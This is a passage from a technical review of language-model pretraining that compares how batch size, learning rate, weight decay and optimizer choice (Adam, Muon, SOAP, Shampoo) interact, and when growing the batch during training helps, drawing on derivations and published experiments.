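The other reports give less evidence for their choice of batch size. The Llama 3 team explains that it used smaller batches early for stability and larger ones later for efficiency, but reports no sweep for the final size. The DeepSeek-V3 report gives its batch sizes without comparing alternatives. Zhou and colleagues used a baseline batch size of four million tokens to train two models with the Qwen3 architecture at a constant learning rate. They describe this size as part of a standard configuration, although their fits on smaller models show that the best batch size grows with the amount of data.

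The rough agreement between these runs and Step Law doesn't confirm the law, because time limits would produce a similar pattern. The runs in the table took between about 60,000 and 3 million steps. Developers who want to finish within a few months must use larger batches when they train on more tokens, whether or not the optimum also rises. DeepSeek-V3's batch is more than three times what Step Law gives, which is outside the range where Schaipp estimates the waste to be below 5%. Either its developers accepted lower token efficiency to finish sooner, or the optimum for that run was higher than Step Law predicts.

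## How should the learning rate change with the batch size?

A larger batch leaves fewer steps for the same number of tokens, so developers usually raise the learning rate to make more progress per step. The right increase depends on the optimizer and on how noisy the gradient still is at that batch size. When the gradient is noisy, a batch four times as large needs four times the learning rate with plain gradient descent and about twice the rate with Adam. Some researchers using Adam keep the rate fixed and raise the weight decay instead.

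### Linear scaling for plain gradient descent

Suppose a run takes k small steps with batch size B and learning rate η, and the true gradient G hardly changes along the way. On average, the steps move the parameters by kηG. The noise in one step has covariance η²Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradient from a single token, so the noise of all k steps adds up to kη²Σ/B. One step on the same tokens, with batch size kB and learning rate η′, gives

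$$\text{average movement}=\eta' G,\qquad \text{noise covariance}=\frac{\eta'^2\,\Sigma}{kB}$$

Setting η′ = kη matches both quantities. This is the linear rule, which keeps η/B constant.

If the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, plain gradient descent covers less distance on the same tokens as the batch grows. With four times the batch and twice the learning rate, it takes a quarter as many steps, each twice as long, and so covers only half the distance. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that some researchers long believed this rule was correct for plain gradient descent. The argument for it is that it keeps the noise of a single step, η²Σ/B, constant. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) still uses this argument to motivate square-root scaling, although it leaves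 out the number of steps.

The linear rule stops working when the gradient changes noticeably over the k small-batch steps that one large-batch step replaces. Under the 2018 formula for the best learning rate, η_max/(1 + B_noise/B), doubling the batch raises the best rate by a smaller factor as the batch grows. The factor is 1.98 at a hundredth of the noise scale, 1.33 at the noise scale, and 1.05 at ten times the noise scale.

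### Square-root scaling for Adam

Adam divides each parameter's gradient by √v, the square root of its average squared gradient. When noise dominates, v is about σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of that parameter's gradient from one token. The change per step is then roughly

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac{\eta\sqrt B}{\sigma}\,g$$

Adam therefore behaves like gradient descent with an effective learning rate of η√B/σ. Under the linear rule, this effective rate must grow in proportion to B. It already contains a factor of √B, so η needs to grow only as √B.

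Malladi and colleagues reach the same result by following a whole run. After S steps, a parameter has moved by Sη√B G/σ on average, with a noise variance of Sη². Substituting S = D/B turns these into DηG/(σ√B) and Dη²/B, and both stay the same for a fixed token budget D if η is proportional to √B. They then proved that, under certain conditions on the noise, the entire path of Adam follows a stochastic differential equation, which describes a steady drift with random jitter. Keeping that equation unchanged when the batch grows by a factor κ requires

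$$\eta'=\sqrt{\kappa}\,\eta,\qquad 1-\beta_1'=\kappa(1-\beta_1),\qquad 1-\beta_2'=\kappa(1-\beta_2),\qquad \epsilon'=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt\kappa}$$

The changes to β₁ and β₂ keep Adam's moving averages spanning roughly the same number of tokens, as in the half-life rule of Marek and colleagues. The constant ε shrinks because √v shrinks. The rule limits how far the batch size can be increased, because with β₁ = 0.9, a tenfold increase would set β₁ to zero and remove momentum.

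When Malladi and colleagues raised the batch from 256 to 8,192 images in tests on small image classifiers, performance changed by at most 3%. For language models, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) differed by at most 0.5 between small and large batches. At a perplexity of 20, that is a difference of 0.025 in loss, more than three times the spread between batches of 126 and 504 sequences in the sweep by Bergsma and colleagues. The rule avoids large failures, but these tests can't show that it gives the best learning rate.

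The derivation also requires the noise in a batch to be much larger than the true gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that no approximation of this kind exists when the noise is much smaller than the gradient.

### A best learning rate that rises and then falls

Combining Adam's effective learning rate with the 2018 formula gives a surprising result. The best effective rate is proportional to B/(B + B_noise), and dividing by √B gives Adam's own learning rate, which is then proportional to √B/(B + B_noise). It rises as √B for small batches, peaks at the noise scale, and falls as 1/√B beyond it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, derived a formula with this shape:

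$$\eta_{\text{opt}}(B)=\frac{2\,\eta_{\text{peak}}}{\sqrt{B_{\text{noise}}/B}+\sqrt{B/B_{\text{noise}}}}$$

Sign descent, used as a stand-in for Adam, predicts that the best learning rate rises and then falls as the batch size B grows. While noise dominates, the average sign of a parameter's gradient grows as √B. The best learning rate is then proportional to √B divided by the sum of a constant and a term proportional to B. That term, without which there would be no peak, comes from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which describe how moving one parameter changes the slope for another. These joint effects largely cancel in a small batch, where the signs are mostly random, but in a large batch many parameters move consistently together, and their combined step overshoots unless the learning rate falls.

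The noise scale in this formula is therefore defined by those pairs of parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues show that progress per step still follows B/(B + B_noise) under this definition, so they could estimate B_noise by fitting the 2018 hyperbola. At extremely large batch sizes, where the noise no longer dominates even for single parameters, √v stops shrinking and the best learning rate levels off above zero.

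They tested the formula on two image classifiers and two language models, one of them a mixture-of-experts model trained with batches from 192,000 to 12 million tokens. For each batch size and learning rate, they trained to a set loss, continued for a fixed number of steps, and recorded which learning rate lowered the loss most. The best rates generally followed the predicted curve, and for one of the image classifiers the curve's peak moved to larger batches as training progressed. For the smaller language model, a curve that rises and levels off without falling also fitted well.

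These tests cover only the next stretch of training, 300 steps for the mixture-of-experts model. A learning rate that lowers the loss most over 300 steps may not be best for a whole run. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that choosing the learning rate greedily at each step makes it decay too quickly when a problem is noisy and its curvature is uneven.

### An example: from 0.5 to 2 million tokens

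Suppose a learning rate of 0.0006 works best with a batch of 0.5 million tokens, and a developer wants to use a batch of 2 million. Two of the rules also require a noise scale, so the table gives the new learning rate for three possible noise scales.

| Rule | Noise scale 0.25 million | Noise scale 1 million | Noise scale 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
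| 2018 formula, gradient descent | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 |
| Square root, Adam | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Peaked, Adam | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |

The answers differ by a factor of six. Every value in the last row is half the value from the 2018 formula, because quadrupling the batch halves the denominator in Adam's update. With a noise scale of 1 million tokens, the peaked rule leaves the learning rate unchanged, because the two batch sizes are equally far from the peak, on opposite sides.

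Measured noise scales can be wrong by a factor of ten, so a developer can't rely on either formula that needs one. Tao and colleagues point out that a directly measured critical batch size shows when a larger batch stays token-efficient, but doesn't determine the right multiplier for Adam's learning rate. Merrill and colleagues, for instance, assumed square-root scaling in their branching test.

### Adjusting weight decay instead

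Changing the batch size also changes how long AdamW's parameters retain old updates. The weight decay λ multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ at every step, so after 1/(ηλ) steps only about 37% of an update remains. Measured in tokens, this memory is B/(ηλ), and as a fraction of the whole run it is

$$\tau=\frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

With a learning rate η = 0.0006 and weight decay λ = 0.1, the memory, 1/(ηλ), is 16,667 steps. In a run on 50 billion tokens, that is 17% of the steps if the batch is 0.5 million tokens and 67% if it is 2 million. Doubling the learning rate for the larger batch, as the square-root rule prescribes, reduces this share only to 33%. Returning it to 17% requires making ηλ four times as large.

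Bergsma and colleagues found that the best value of τ stays nearly constant as the batch size changes. For their 610-million-parameter model, this held from 63 to 2,016 sequences, or about 129,000 to 4.1 million tokens, so the best weight decay was proportional to batch size over that range. The best τ drifted only at larger batch sizes. When they tuned the learning rate instead, they could not raise it in proportion to the batch size, because above a certain rate the loss spiked and training never recovered.

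Tuning the weight decay gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes. The advantage was small up to 1,008 sequences but reached 0.032 at 8,064. At 2,016, tuning the learning rate was better by 0.012. Bergsma and colleagues recommend adjusting the weight decay and keeping the learning rate fixed, which works more reliably across batch sizes.

The best τ falls as the number of tokens per parameter grows, from about 1 at one token per parameter to 0.01 at a thousand, roughly as a power law with exponent −0.52. For a fixed model size, the best product of learning rate and weight decay is therefore proportional to B/D^0.48. If B grows as the square root of D, this product stays nearly constant.

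Other researchers split the adjustment between the two settings. In their dataset comparison, Cai and colleagues multiplied both the learning rate and the weight decay by √k when they increased the batch by a factor k, and replaced β₂ with its kth power. For a fourfold increase, the three recipes give:

| Recipe | Learning rate | Weight decay | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
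| Malladi and colleagues | 0.0012 | not specified | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Cai and colleagues | 0.0012 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 0.0006 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The last two recipes differ less than they seem to. Suppose each update has a fixed length u before the learning rate multiplies it, and is perpendicular to the existing weights. Each step then shrinks the squared length of the weights by a fraction of about 2ηλ and adds η²u². These effects balance when the squared length is ηu²/(2λ), and from then on each step changes the weights by a relative amount of

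$$\frac{\eta u}{\sqrt{\eta u^2/(2\lambda)}}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

Both recipes quadruple ηλ and so double the relative size of a step. Raising only the weight decay therefore amounts to square-root scaling once training has run long enough for the weights to reach this balance. Before then, Cai and colleagues' recipe takes larger steps.

### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Adam treats every parameter separately, but most parameters of a transformer belong to matrices. Several newer optimizers use that structure. The gradient for a matrix is itself a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into simple patterns, each with its own strength:

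$$G=U\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1,s_2,\dots)\,V^{\top}$$

Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to one, so its update is UVᵀ. In practice, it first averages recent gradients with momentum and then approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. If a gradient has two patterns with strengths 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both.

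Shampoo maintains running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, which record how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together. Its update is L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4), which likewise evens out strong and weak patterns. Khona and colleagues note that Shampoo without any averaging gives exactly UVᵀ. SOAP uses L and R only to choose axes. It rotates the gradient to those axes, applies Adam, and rotates the result back.

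*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* measured the best learning rate for a version of Muon that holds each weight matrix at a constant length. Weight decay has almost no effect in this setup, so the learning rate alone sets the relative size of each step. For the 208-million-parameter model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, the sweep gave

$$\eta_{\text{opt}}=4.66\times10^{-6}\,B^{0.558}$$

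The best learning rate rose from about 0.005 at a batch size of 256,000 tokens to 0.015 at 2 million. In the fit, a fourfold increase in batch size multiplies the best rate by 2.17, compared with 2 under the square-root rule and 4 under the linear rule. The fit uses only four batch sizes, and 5% errors in opposite directions in the best rates for the smallest and largest batches would change the exponent by about 0.05, so the result hardly differs from the square-root rule. The best rate also shows no peak up to 2 million tokens. However, the experiment used Muon over a full training run, while the formula that predicts a peak describes sign descent over a short stretch of training.

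This measurement is consistent with Bergsma and colleagues' advice. If the relative step should grow as √B, a developer can raise the learning rate when the length of the weights is constant, or raise the weight decay in proportion to B when the length varies.

### A search through 216 rules

Dang and colleagues tested whether any scaling rule for Muon works across different settings. They derived two candidate rules from theory, one of them by matching a stochastic differential equation for Muon, as Malladi and colleagues did for Adam. When the batch size grows by a factor of κ, this rule multiplies the learning rate by κ, raises the momentum coefficient to the power κ, and leaves weight decay unchanged. The learning rate scales linearly because the size of Muon's update doesn't depend on the batch size. With a batch four times as large, training takes a quarter as many steps, so each step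 must be four times as long.

The other candidate minimizes an upper bound on a measure of how far training is from a stationary point. With γ = ηλ, the part of the bound that depends on γ is

$$\frac{c_1B}{D\gamma}+c_2\gamma$$

The first term is the initial gap spread over D/B steps, and the second is the penalty for taking long steps. Their sum is lowest when γ = √(c₁B/(c₂D)), so with constant weight decay, the learning rate should grow as √B.

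The team compared these candidates with a grid of alternatives. They trained a language model with Muon for its matrices and AdamW for its other parameters, and tuned all settings at 128,000 tokens per batch. They then raised the batch size to 256,000, 512,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens, always training on 1.7 billion tokens in total. Each of the two learning rates and the matrix weight decay could stay fixed, grow as the square root of the batch size, or grow linearly with it. Each of the three momentum and averaging coefficients could stay fixed or change so that it averaged over the same number of tokens. Together, these choices gave 3³ × 2³ = 216 rules. The team also tested a similar grid of 648 rules on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-5M, a large set of small pictures.

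In language modeling, both theoretical rules did worse than no adjustment at batch sizes of 1 million tokens or more. The best single rule kept both learning rates fixed and raised the matrix weight decay linearly with batch size, as Bergsma and colleagues recommend for AdamW. For the image classifier, this rule did no better than leaving every setting unchanged. The best rule for the classifier scaled both learning rates with √B and kept weight decay constant, as the convergence bound suggests. Its loss stayed within 0.006 of the loss after full retuning.

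The best rule also changed with batch size within the language-model experiment. At 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, it scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. At 1 and 2 million, it kept the learning rate fixed and scaled weight decay linearly. The best overall rules in both settings kept the momentum coefficients for Muon and Adam fixed, contrary to the rule of Malladi and colleagues. Dang and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may differ because the image classifier gets much closer to convergence. Picking the best of 216 rules on the same runs favors rules that did well by chance, so small differences between the leading rules are weak evidence that one is better.

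### The noisy quadratic model

To explain why no rule worked everywhere, Dang and colleagues turned to the noisy quadratic model. It is the sum of independent valleys that Zhang, Li and colleagues used in 2019 to explain critical batch sizes. In direction i, the loss has curvature hᵢ, the parameter is θᵢ away from the bottom, and the gradient from a batch is

$$g_i=h_i\theta_i+\sqrt{\frac{c_i}{B}}\;z_i$$

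where cᵢ is the gradient variance of one example and zᵢ is a standard normal random number. The ratio hᵢ²/cᵢ, which they call the curvature-to-noise ratio, determines how clearly a batch shows which way to go. Muon applied to a matrix with a single entry is just sign descent, so they used sign descent with momentum to represent it.

Two examples without momentum show why the ratio of gradient to noise matters. Suppose that the true gradient in one direction is a tenth of the noise in a batch. The batch gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, so the average movement is 8% of a full step. Quadrupling the batch raises the average movement to 16%. With a quarter as many steps, the learning rate must then double to cover the same distance. Now suppose that the true gradient is twice the noise. The average movement is already 95% of a full step and can rise only to 100%, so the learning rate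 must rise by a factor of 3.8 to cover the same distance in a quarter of the steps.

The learning rate should thus scale with the square root of the batch size in noisy directions and nearly linearly in clear ones. A neural network has both kinds of direction, so no single exponent suits all of them. When the team tuned the learning rate for a single valley at many batch sizes, the scaling of the best rate shifted from square-root toward linear as the curvature-to-noise ratio increased. With three valleys, which of the two theoretical rules worked better depended on both the old and the new batch size. The valley model can't produce the peak that Li, Zhao and colleagues predict, because its valleys are independent and the peak requires links between parameters.

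The earlier experiment with the 768 sharpest directions tested this explanation in a real language model. It started from a checkpoint of the run with 128,000 tokens per batch and gave two copies of Muon the same gradients. One copy produced an update at every step. The other averaged 16 gradients before each update, to imitate a batch of 2 million tokens, and used four times the learning rate. For 1,024 small-batch steps, or 134 million tokens, the small-batch copy updated the model along the chosen directions and the large-batch copy updated it along all others.

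In branches that started between steps 1,000 and 9,000, keeping small-batch updates in only the 16 sharpest directions removed at most 27% of the gap in loss, while keeping them in all 768 removed up to 59.5%. In branches that started at steps 11,000 and 12,000, after the learning rate had begun to decay, the choice of directions made no significant difference.

This is strong evidence that a few sharp directions cause much of the immediate damage. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because the team selected directions by curvature alone and did not measure the noise in each. The team also measured the loss soon after the change, and the effect on the final loss of a full run could be different.

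### Why optimizers change places

If the right learning rate depends on the direction, the best optimizer could depend on the batch size, since optimizers differ in how far they move along sharp and flat directions. Dang and colleagues compared Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on 1.7 billion tokens, retuning each at every batch size. Lion is another optimizer that uses only the signs of averaged gradients.

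SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012. At 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo, which was then the best. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens and lost to it by 0.0037 at 2 million. Those two gaps between Muon and Shampoo are small enough that chance could matter, but SOAP's drop is too large for that. Shampoo also replaced SOAP as the best when the team kept the weight matrices at constant length instead of using weight decay.

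A calculation with two valleys shows how such a reversal can happen even with perfect tuning. It compares plain gradient descent with Newton's method, which divides each gradient by the curvature and so approaches the bottom equally fast in every direction. The sharp valley has curvature 1, no noise and a starting distance of 1. The flat one has curvature 0.01, a gradient variance of 0.01 per example and a starting distance of 2. Both methods may use 100 examples, with the best constant learning rate in each case. The expected final losses are:

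| Batch size | Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0045 | 0.0088 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0196 | 0.0050 |

With small batches, Newton's method has to use a low learning rate everywhere, because dividing by the curvature magnifies the noise in the flat valley a hundredfold. Gradient descent doesn't magnify this noise, and it takes enough steps to make progress in the flat valley. With a single large step, gradient descent reaches the bottom of the sharp valley but barely moves in the flat one, while Newton's method nearly reaches the bottom of both. Dang and colleagues proved, with or without optimally tuned momentum, that for any sufficiently large number of examples there is a two-valley problem in which gradient descent does better with small batches and Newton's method does better with a single large step.

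The theorem shows that a reversal is possible but doesn't explain this one, because Shampoo and SOAP differ in subtler ways than these two methods. Other experiments found a different order. According to Dang and colleagues, SOAP's lead over Shampoo grew as the batch size rose from 256,000 to 2 million tokens in the original SOAP study, which used a different version of SOAP and a different model. Khona and colleagues found a variant of SOAP slightly ahead of Muon at about 24 million tokens per batch.

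Token budgets may explain part of the disagreement. A batch of 2 million tokens is very large for a run of 1.7 billion, because it leaves about 850 steps and exceeds the critical batch size of 1.8 million that Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts for this budget with AdamW. Implementation matters too. Khona and colleagues traced severe instability in SOAP to the standard code, which updates the axes only every ten steps or so, without using the current gradient. Early in large-batch training, the loss landscape can change a lot in ten steps, and an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Updating the axes at every step with the current gradient removed the loss spikes.

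### Does Muon raise the critical batch size?

Muon probably does allow larger batches than AdamW, but the published comparisons don't establish by how much. *Spectral Lens* (2026) suggests that Muon benefits more from a larger batch because it gives noise patterns in the gradient the same strength as real ones. In a small batch, many patterns are mostly noise. A larger batch weakens these patterns and makes the direction of the update more accurate. The paper also cites concurrent work that found a substantially larger critical batch size for Muon than for Adam.

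*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, compares how many tokens AdamW and Muon need to reach the same loss, with batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW always needed more. For models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, it needed about 2 billion extra tokens to reach a loss of 3.2. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's generally increased with batch size at higher target losses, and at least held steady at lower ones.

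The study warns that this ratio doesn't measure a critical batch size, because it depends on how quickly each optimizer loses efficiency beyond its own limit. With the 2018 hyperbola, however, the connection is simple:

$$\frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{Muon}}}=\frac{D_{\min,\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\min,\text{Muon}}}\cdot\frac{1+B/B_{\text{crit, AdamW}}}{1+B/B_{\text{crit, Muon}}}$$

The ratio rises with batch size only if Muon's critical batch size is larger than the other optimizer's, and stays constant if the two are equal. If the hyperbola holds for both optimizers, the data therefore suggest that Muon's critical batch size is larger at higher losses and at least as large at lower losses.

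Khona and colleagues tested much larger batches, of up to 100 million tokens, and found that Muon and SOAP remained efficient while AdamW deteriorated. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token, on 3 trillion tokens. With Muon and a batch of about 50 million tokens, the model scored 74.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 73.4 with AdamW at 25 million. With Muon at 75 million, it still scored 74.0.

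AdamW's settings, as well as the batch size, may have hurt its results. Khona and colleagues used the square-root rule for the learning rate and a constant weight decay of 0.1, whereas Bergsma and colleagues found that AdamW becomes unstable at high learning rates and does better with more weight decay. The larger-batch runs on the 30-billion-parameter model also began with smaller batches, unlike the AdamW baseline. Still, AdamW deteriorated roughly where the law of Bergsma and colleagues predicts. That law, extended far beyond its data, gives a critical batch size of 34 million tokens for a run on 1 trillion tokens and 56 million for 3 trillion.

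By contrast, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that Muon needed fewer tokens than AdamW at small and moderate batch sizes in a language model with 320 million parameters, but this advantage narrowed at the largest batch sizes. Muon's critical batch size also fell as the momentum coefficient increased. Dang and colleagues note that the study used the square-root rule to set learning rates without checking whether that was best, so a poor learning rate could account for the narrowing.

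*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that changes to the architecture and the optimizer together shifted the predicted best settings toward substantially larger batches and higher learning rates. The team checked the batch-size prediction on a model with 10.8 billion parameters (0.89 billion active), trained on 4 trillion tokens. Because both changes were made at once, the shift can't be attributed to the optimizer alone.

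## Should the batch grow during training?

The critical batch size rises as a model learns, so a constant batch may be too large at the start of a run and needlessly small at the end. Many developers therefore start with small batches and enlarge them in stages. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-01, Nemotron-4 and GLM-4.5 among the models trained this way. A growing batch can shorten a run, lower its final loss, or do some of both. The apparent benefit depends heavily on the constant batch size used for comparison.

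### The predicted saving

The 2018 theory includes a rule for growing the batch. Let b be the noise scale at some moment in training, so that matching one noiseless step takes 1 + b/B steps and b + B tokens. Enlarging the batch by one token adds one token to this cost and removes b/B² steps, so each step saved costs B²/b tokens. If that price were lower at one point in the run than at another, a developer could enlarge the batch where steps are cheap to save, shrink it where they are expensive, and finish sooner on the same tokens. The best schedule therefore keeps the price at a constant value r:

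$$\frac{B^2}{b}=r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B=\sqrt{r\,b}$$

The batch should grow only with the square root of the noise scale. If saving one training step is worth processing 400,000 extra tokens, the best batch is 200,000 tokens when the noise scale is 100,000 tokens, and 800,000 when the noise scale rises to 1.6 million.

With this schedule, the trade-off between steps and tokens is still a hyperbola, but a slightly better one:

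$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}}-1\right)=\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\frac{(\text{mean of }\sqrt{b}\,)^2}{\text{mean of }b}$$

The means are taken over the noiseless steps. If the noise scale is constant, γ = 1 and growing the batch has no benefit. γ falls as the noise scale varies more. For the classifier of photographed house numbers, the critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of noiseless steps, which gives γ = 0.96. With that value, growing the batch saves 2% of the steps when training uses twice the minimum number of tokens. A test on this classifier showed a modest gain that was in places larger than predicted, possibly because the learning rate rose along with the batch, which may have helped early training.

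The predicted saving for language models is also small. Suppose the critical batch size grows as the square root of the tokens processed, roughly in line with the measured power laws. It then grows in proportion to the number of noiseless steps, and γ is 8/9. The growing batch therefore saves at most 11% of the steps compared with a constant batch that uses the same number of tokens.

### The OLMo warmup run

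Merrill and colleagues report a much larger saving, 43%, but they measured it against a small constant batch. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model three times on 608 billion tokens. Two runs used constant batches, one of 4.2 million tokens and the other of 16.8 million. The third started at 4.2 million and doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The team chose these two points by eye from its branching measurements and multiplied the learning rate by √2 at each doubling. Every run then went through mid-training, another 50 billion tokens during which the learning rate fell to zero.

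| Batch | Loss before mid-training | Loss after mid-training | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million tokens | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0% |
| Growing from 4.2 to 16.8 million | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 16.8 million tokens | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

The growing batch gave the lowest loss, but its lead over the small batch shrank from 0.0166 to 0.0053 during mid-training. Much of the earlier lead therefore probably came from noise that lowering the learning rate removes anyway. Merrill and colleagues also measured the loss on two held-out text collections and on the correct answers to standard test questions, before and after mid-training. The growing batch was best in three of these six comparisons, and the small batch was best in the other three, including both on the test questions.

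The large constant batch took 75% fewer steps than the small one and ended with a loss only 0.002 higher. The growing batch shows that OLMo can train in 43% fewer steps without a higher loss. A constant batch of about 7.4 million tokens would have taken as many steps as the growing batch, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show how much of the 43% saving requires growing the batch.

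### Growing the batch instead of lowering the learning rate

Developers normally lower the learning rate late in training to reduce noise, and a larger batch also reduces noise. Merrill and colleagues recount that in 2018 Smith and colleagues explored increasing the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate for image classifiers. Under the linear rule for plain gradient descent, only the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) matters, so doubling the batch has about the same effect as halving the learning rate but takes half as many steps.

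Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *Seesaw*, extended this idea to Adam. Because Adam's effective learning rate is proportional to η√B when noise dominates, η/√B takes the place of η/B. Dividing the learning rate by α and multiplying the batch by β has the same effect as halving the learning rate if

$$\alpha\sqrt{\beta}=2$$

Where an ordinary schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw divides it by α = √2 and multiplies the batch size by β = 2. Using α = 1 and β = 4 would save more steps, but it doubles the effective learning rate at each change, until training becomes unstable. Seesaw keeps the effective rate constant, which is the limit the theory allows. In tests with a 150-million-parameter model, schedules beyond this limit gave a higher loss.

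When the ordinary schedule would have lowered the learning rate to a fraction f of its peak, Seesaw's batch is 1/f times its starting size, so that part of training takes a fraction f of the steps. For a learning rate that follows a quarter of a cosine wave down to zero, the whole run takes

$$\int_0^1\cos\left(\frac{\pi x}{2}\right)dx=\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.64$$

of the original steps, a saving of 36%. Meterez and colleagues checked this on models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in sequences of 1,024 tokens:

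| Parameters | Starting batch, in sequences | Loss with cosine schedule | Loss with Seesaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 256 | 3.0353 | 3.0346 |
| 150 million | 1,024 | 3.1214 | 3.1318 |
| 300 million | 512 | 2.8696 | 2.8700 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 2.9369 | 2.9490 |
| 600 million | 512 | 2.6988 | 2.6944 |
| 600 million | 1,024 | 2.7128 | 2.7132 |

Seesaw matched the cosine schedule when the starting batch was at or below the critical batch size, which the team estimated at 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences for the three models. With larger starting batches, Seesaw did worse, and the gap widened as the batch grew. To see why, suppose a parameter is 0.3 from its best value and every step has length 1. The parameter then alternates between 0.3 on one side and 0.7 on the other. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, but only a shorter step can bring the parameter closer.

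A constant batch that finishes in the same number of steps as Seesaw would be about 1.5 times Seesaw's starting batch. For the largest model, interpolating between the results for 512 and 1,024 sequences gives a loss of about 2.707 for such a batch, compared with 2.694 for Seesaw. Growing the batch therefore seems to help more than expected from the 2018 calculation. A likely reason is that a falling learning rate raises the noise scale, so the useful batch size grows much more toward the end of training than it would from the model's improvement alone.

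Other teams don't lower the learning rate when they enlarge the batch. For one doubling of the batch, the three recipes compare as follows:

| Recipe | Learning rate η | η/√B | Effective rate, η√B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | × 1.41 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | × 1 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
| Meterez and colleagues | × 0.71 | × 0.5 | × 1 |

Meterez and colleagues argue that the first recipe will eventually make training diverge, because each doubling of the batch also doubles the effective learning rate. OLMo's training did not diverge after two doublings. How many it takes depends on how close the run starts to the stability limit, and the argument holds only while noise dominates the gradient.

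### Lower loss without fewer steps

Zhou and colleagues used a growing batch to lower the loss, not to save time. They compared a constant batch of 4 million tokens with one that started at 2 million and grew to 4, 5 and then 6 million, increasing it every 125 billion tokens. If the last stage was as long as the others, the growing batch took about 12% more steps. It gave a lower training loss and better scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test for both a dense and a mixture-of-experts model with the Qwen3 architecture.

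The learning rate was constant in these runs, so the schedule acted partly like learning-rate decay. Measured by η/√B, it was like starting with a learning rate 41% higher than the baseline's and ending with one 18% lower. But a temporary reduction in noise can't explain the whole gain, because the advantage remained when both runs followed a cosine schedule, and also when they continued for 100 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its value.

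Raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size brought no further improvement. This fits this interpretation, because the higher learning rate would cancel the reduction in η/√B. Lowering the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01 made both runs worse and nearly removed the difference between them. Weaker weight decay eventually makes each step smaller relative to the weights, which may leave less noise for a larger batch to remove. Zhou and colleagues did not test other constant batches, so a constant batch of 3 or 6 million might also have beaten their baseline.

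### What happens at a switch

Adam's running averages still reflect the old batch size for a while after a switch. When noise dominates, v, the average of squared gradients, is twice as large as it should be just after the batch doubles, which makes updates too small by a factor of √2. The excess in v takes 13.5 steps to halve with β₂ = 0.95 and 693 steps with β₂ = 0.999. The momentum average also still contains noisy gradients from the smaller batches, and a higher learning rate amplifies their effect, which can briefly raise the loss.

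Tao and colleagues saw a longer-lasting effect. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 23.1 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active per token, on about 2.07 trillion tokens. They raised the batch size from 1 Mi to 2, 3, 6, 9, 15 and 24 Mi tokens, making the increases to 9, 15 and 24 Mi after about 409 billion, 777 billion and 1.375 trillion tokens. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The loss kept falling throughout, and its curve bent visibly downward at the later increases, as if the learning rate had dropped slightly.

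In other tuning runs, the team found that an exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.5 kept the curve smoother. This raises the learning rate by an extra 2% at each doubling, or 10% over the increase from 1 to 24 Mi. With β₂ = 0.95, the slow adjustment of v lasts only a few dozen steps, too brief to explain a bend that remained visible for thousands, although its effect would be in the right direction. Tao and colleagues therefore present 0.53 as a setting that worked for them, not as a general law. A smoother curve doesn't guarantee a lower final loss, and they don't compare final losses for the two exponents.

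### Early or late?

A developer who wants the fewest steps should increase the batch size as soon as that can be done without harming training. Wang and colleagues instead looked for the schedule that gives the lowest loss on a fixed number of tokens, and found that it is often best to increase the batch size late in training.

They studied linear regression with plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate, in a setting much like the one Zhang, Morwani and colleagues analyzed. If t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the loss above its minimum is approximately

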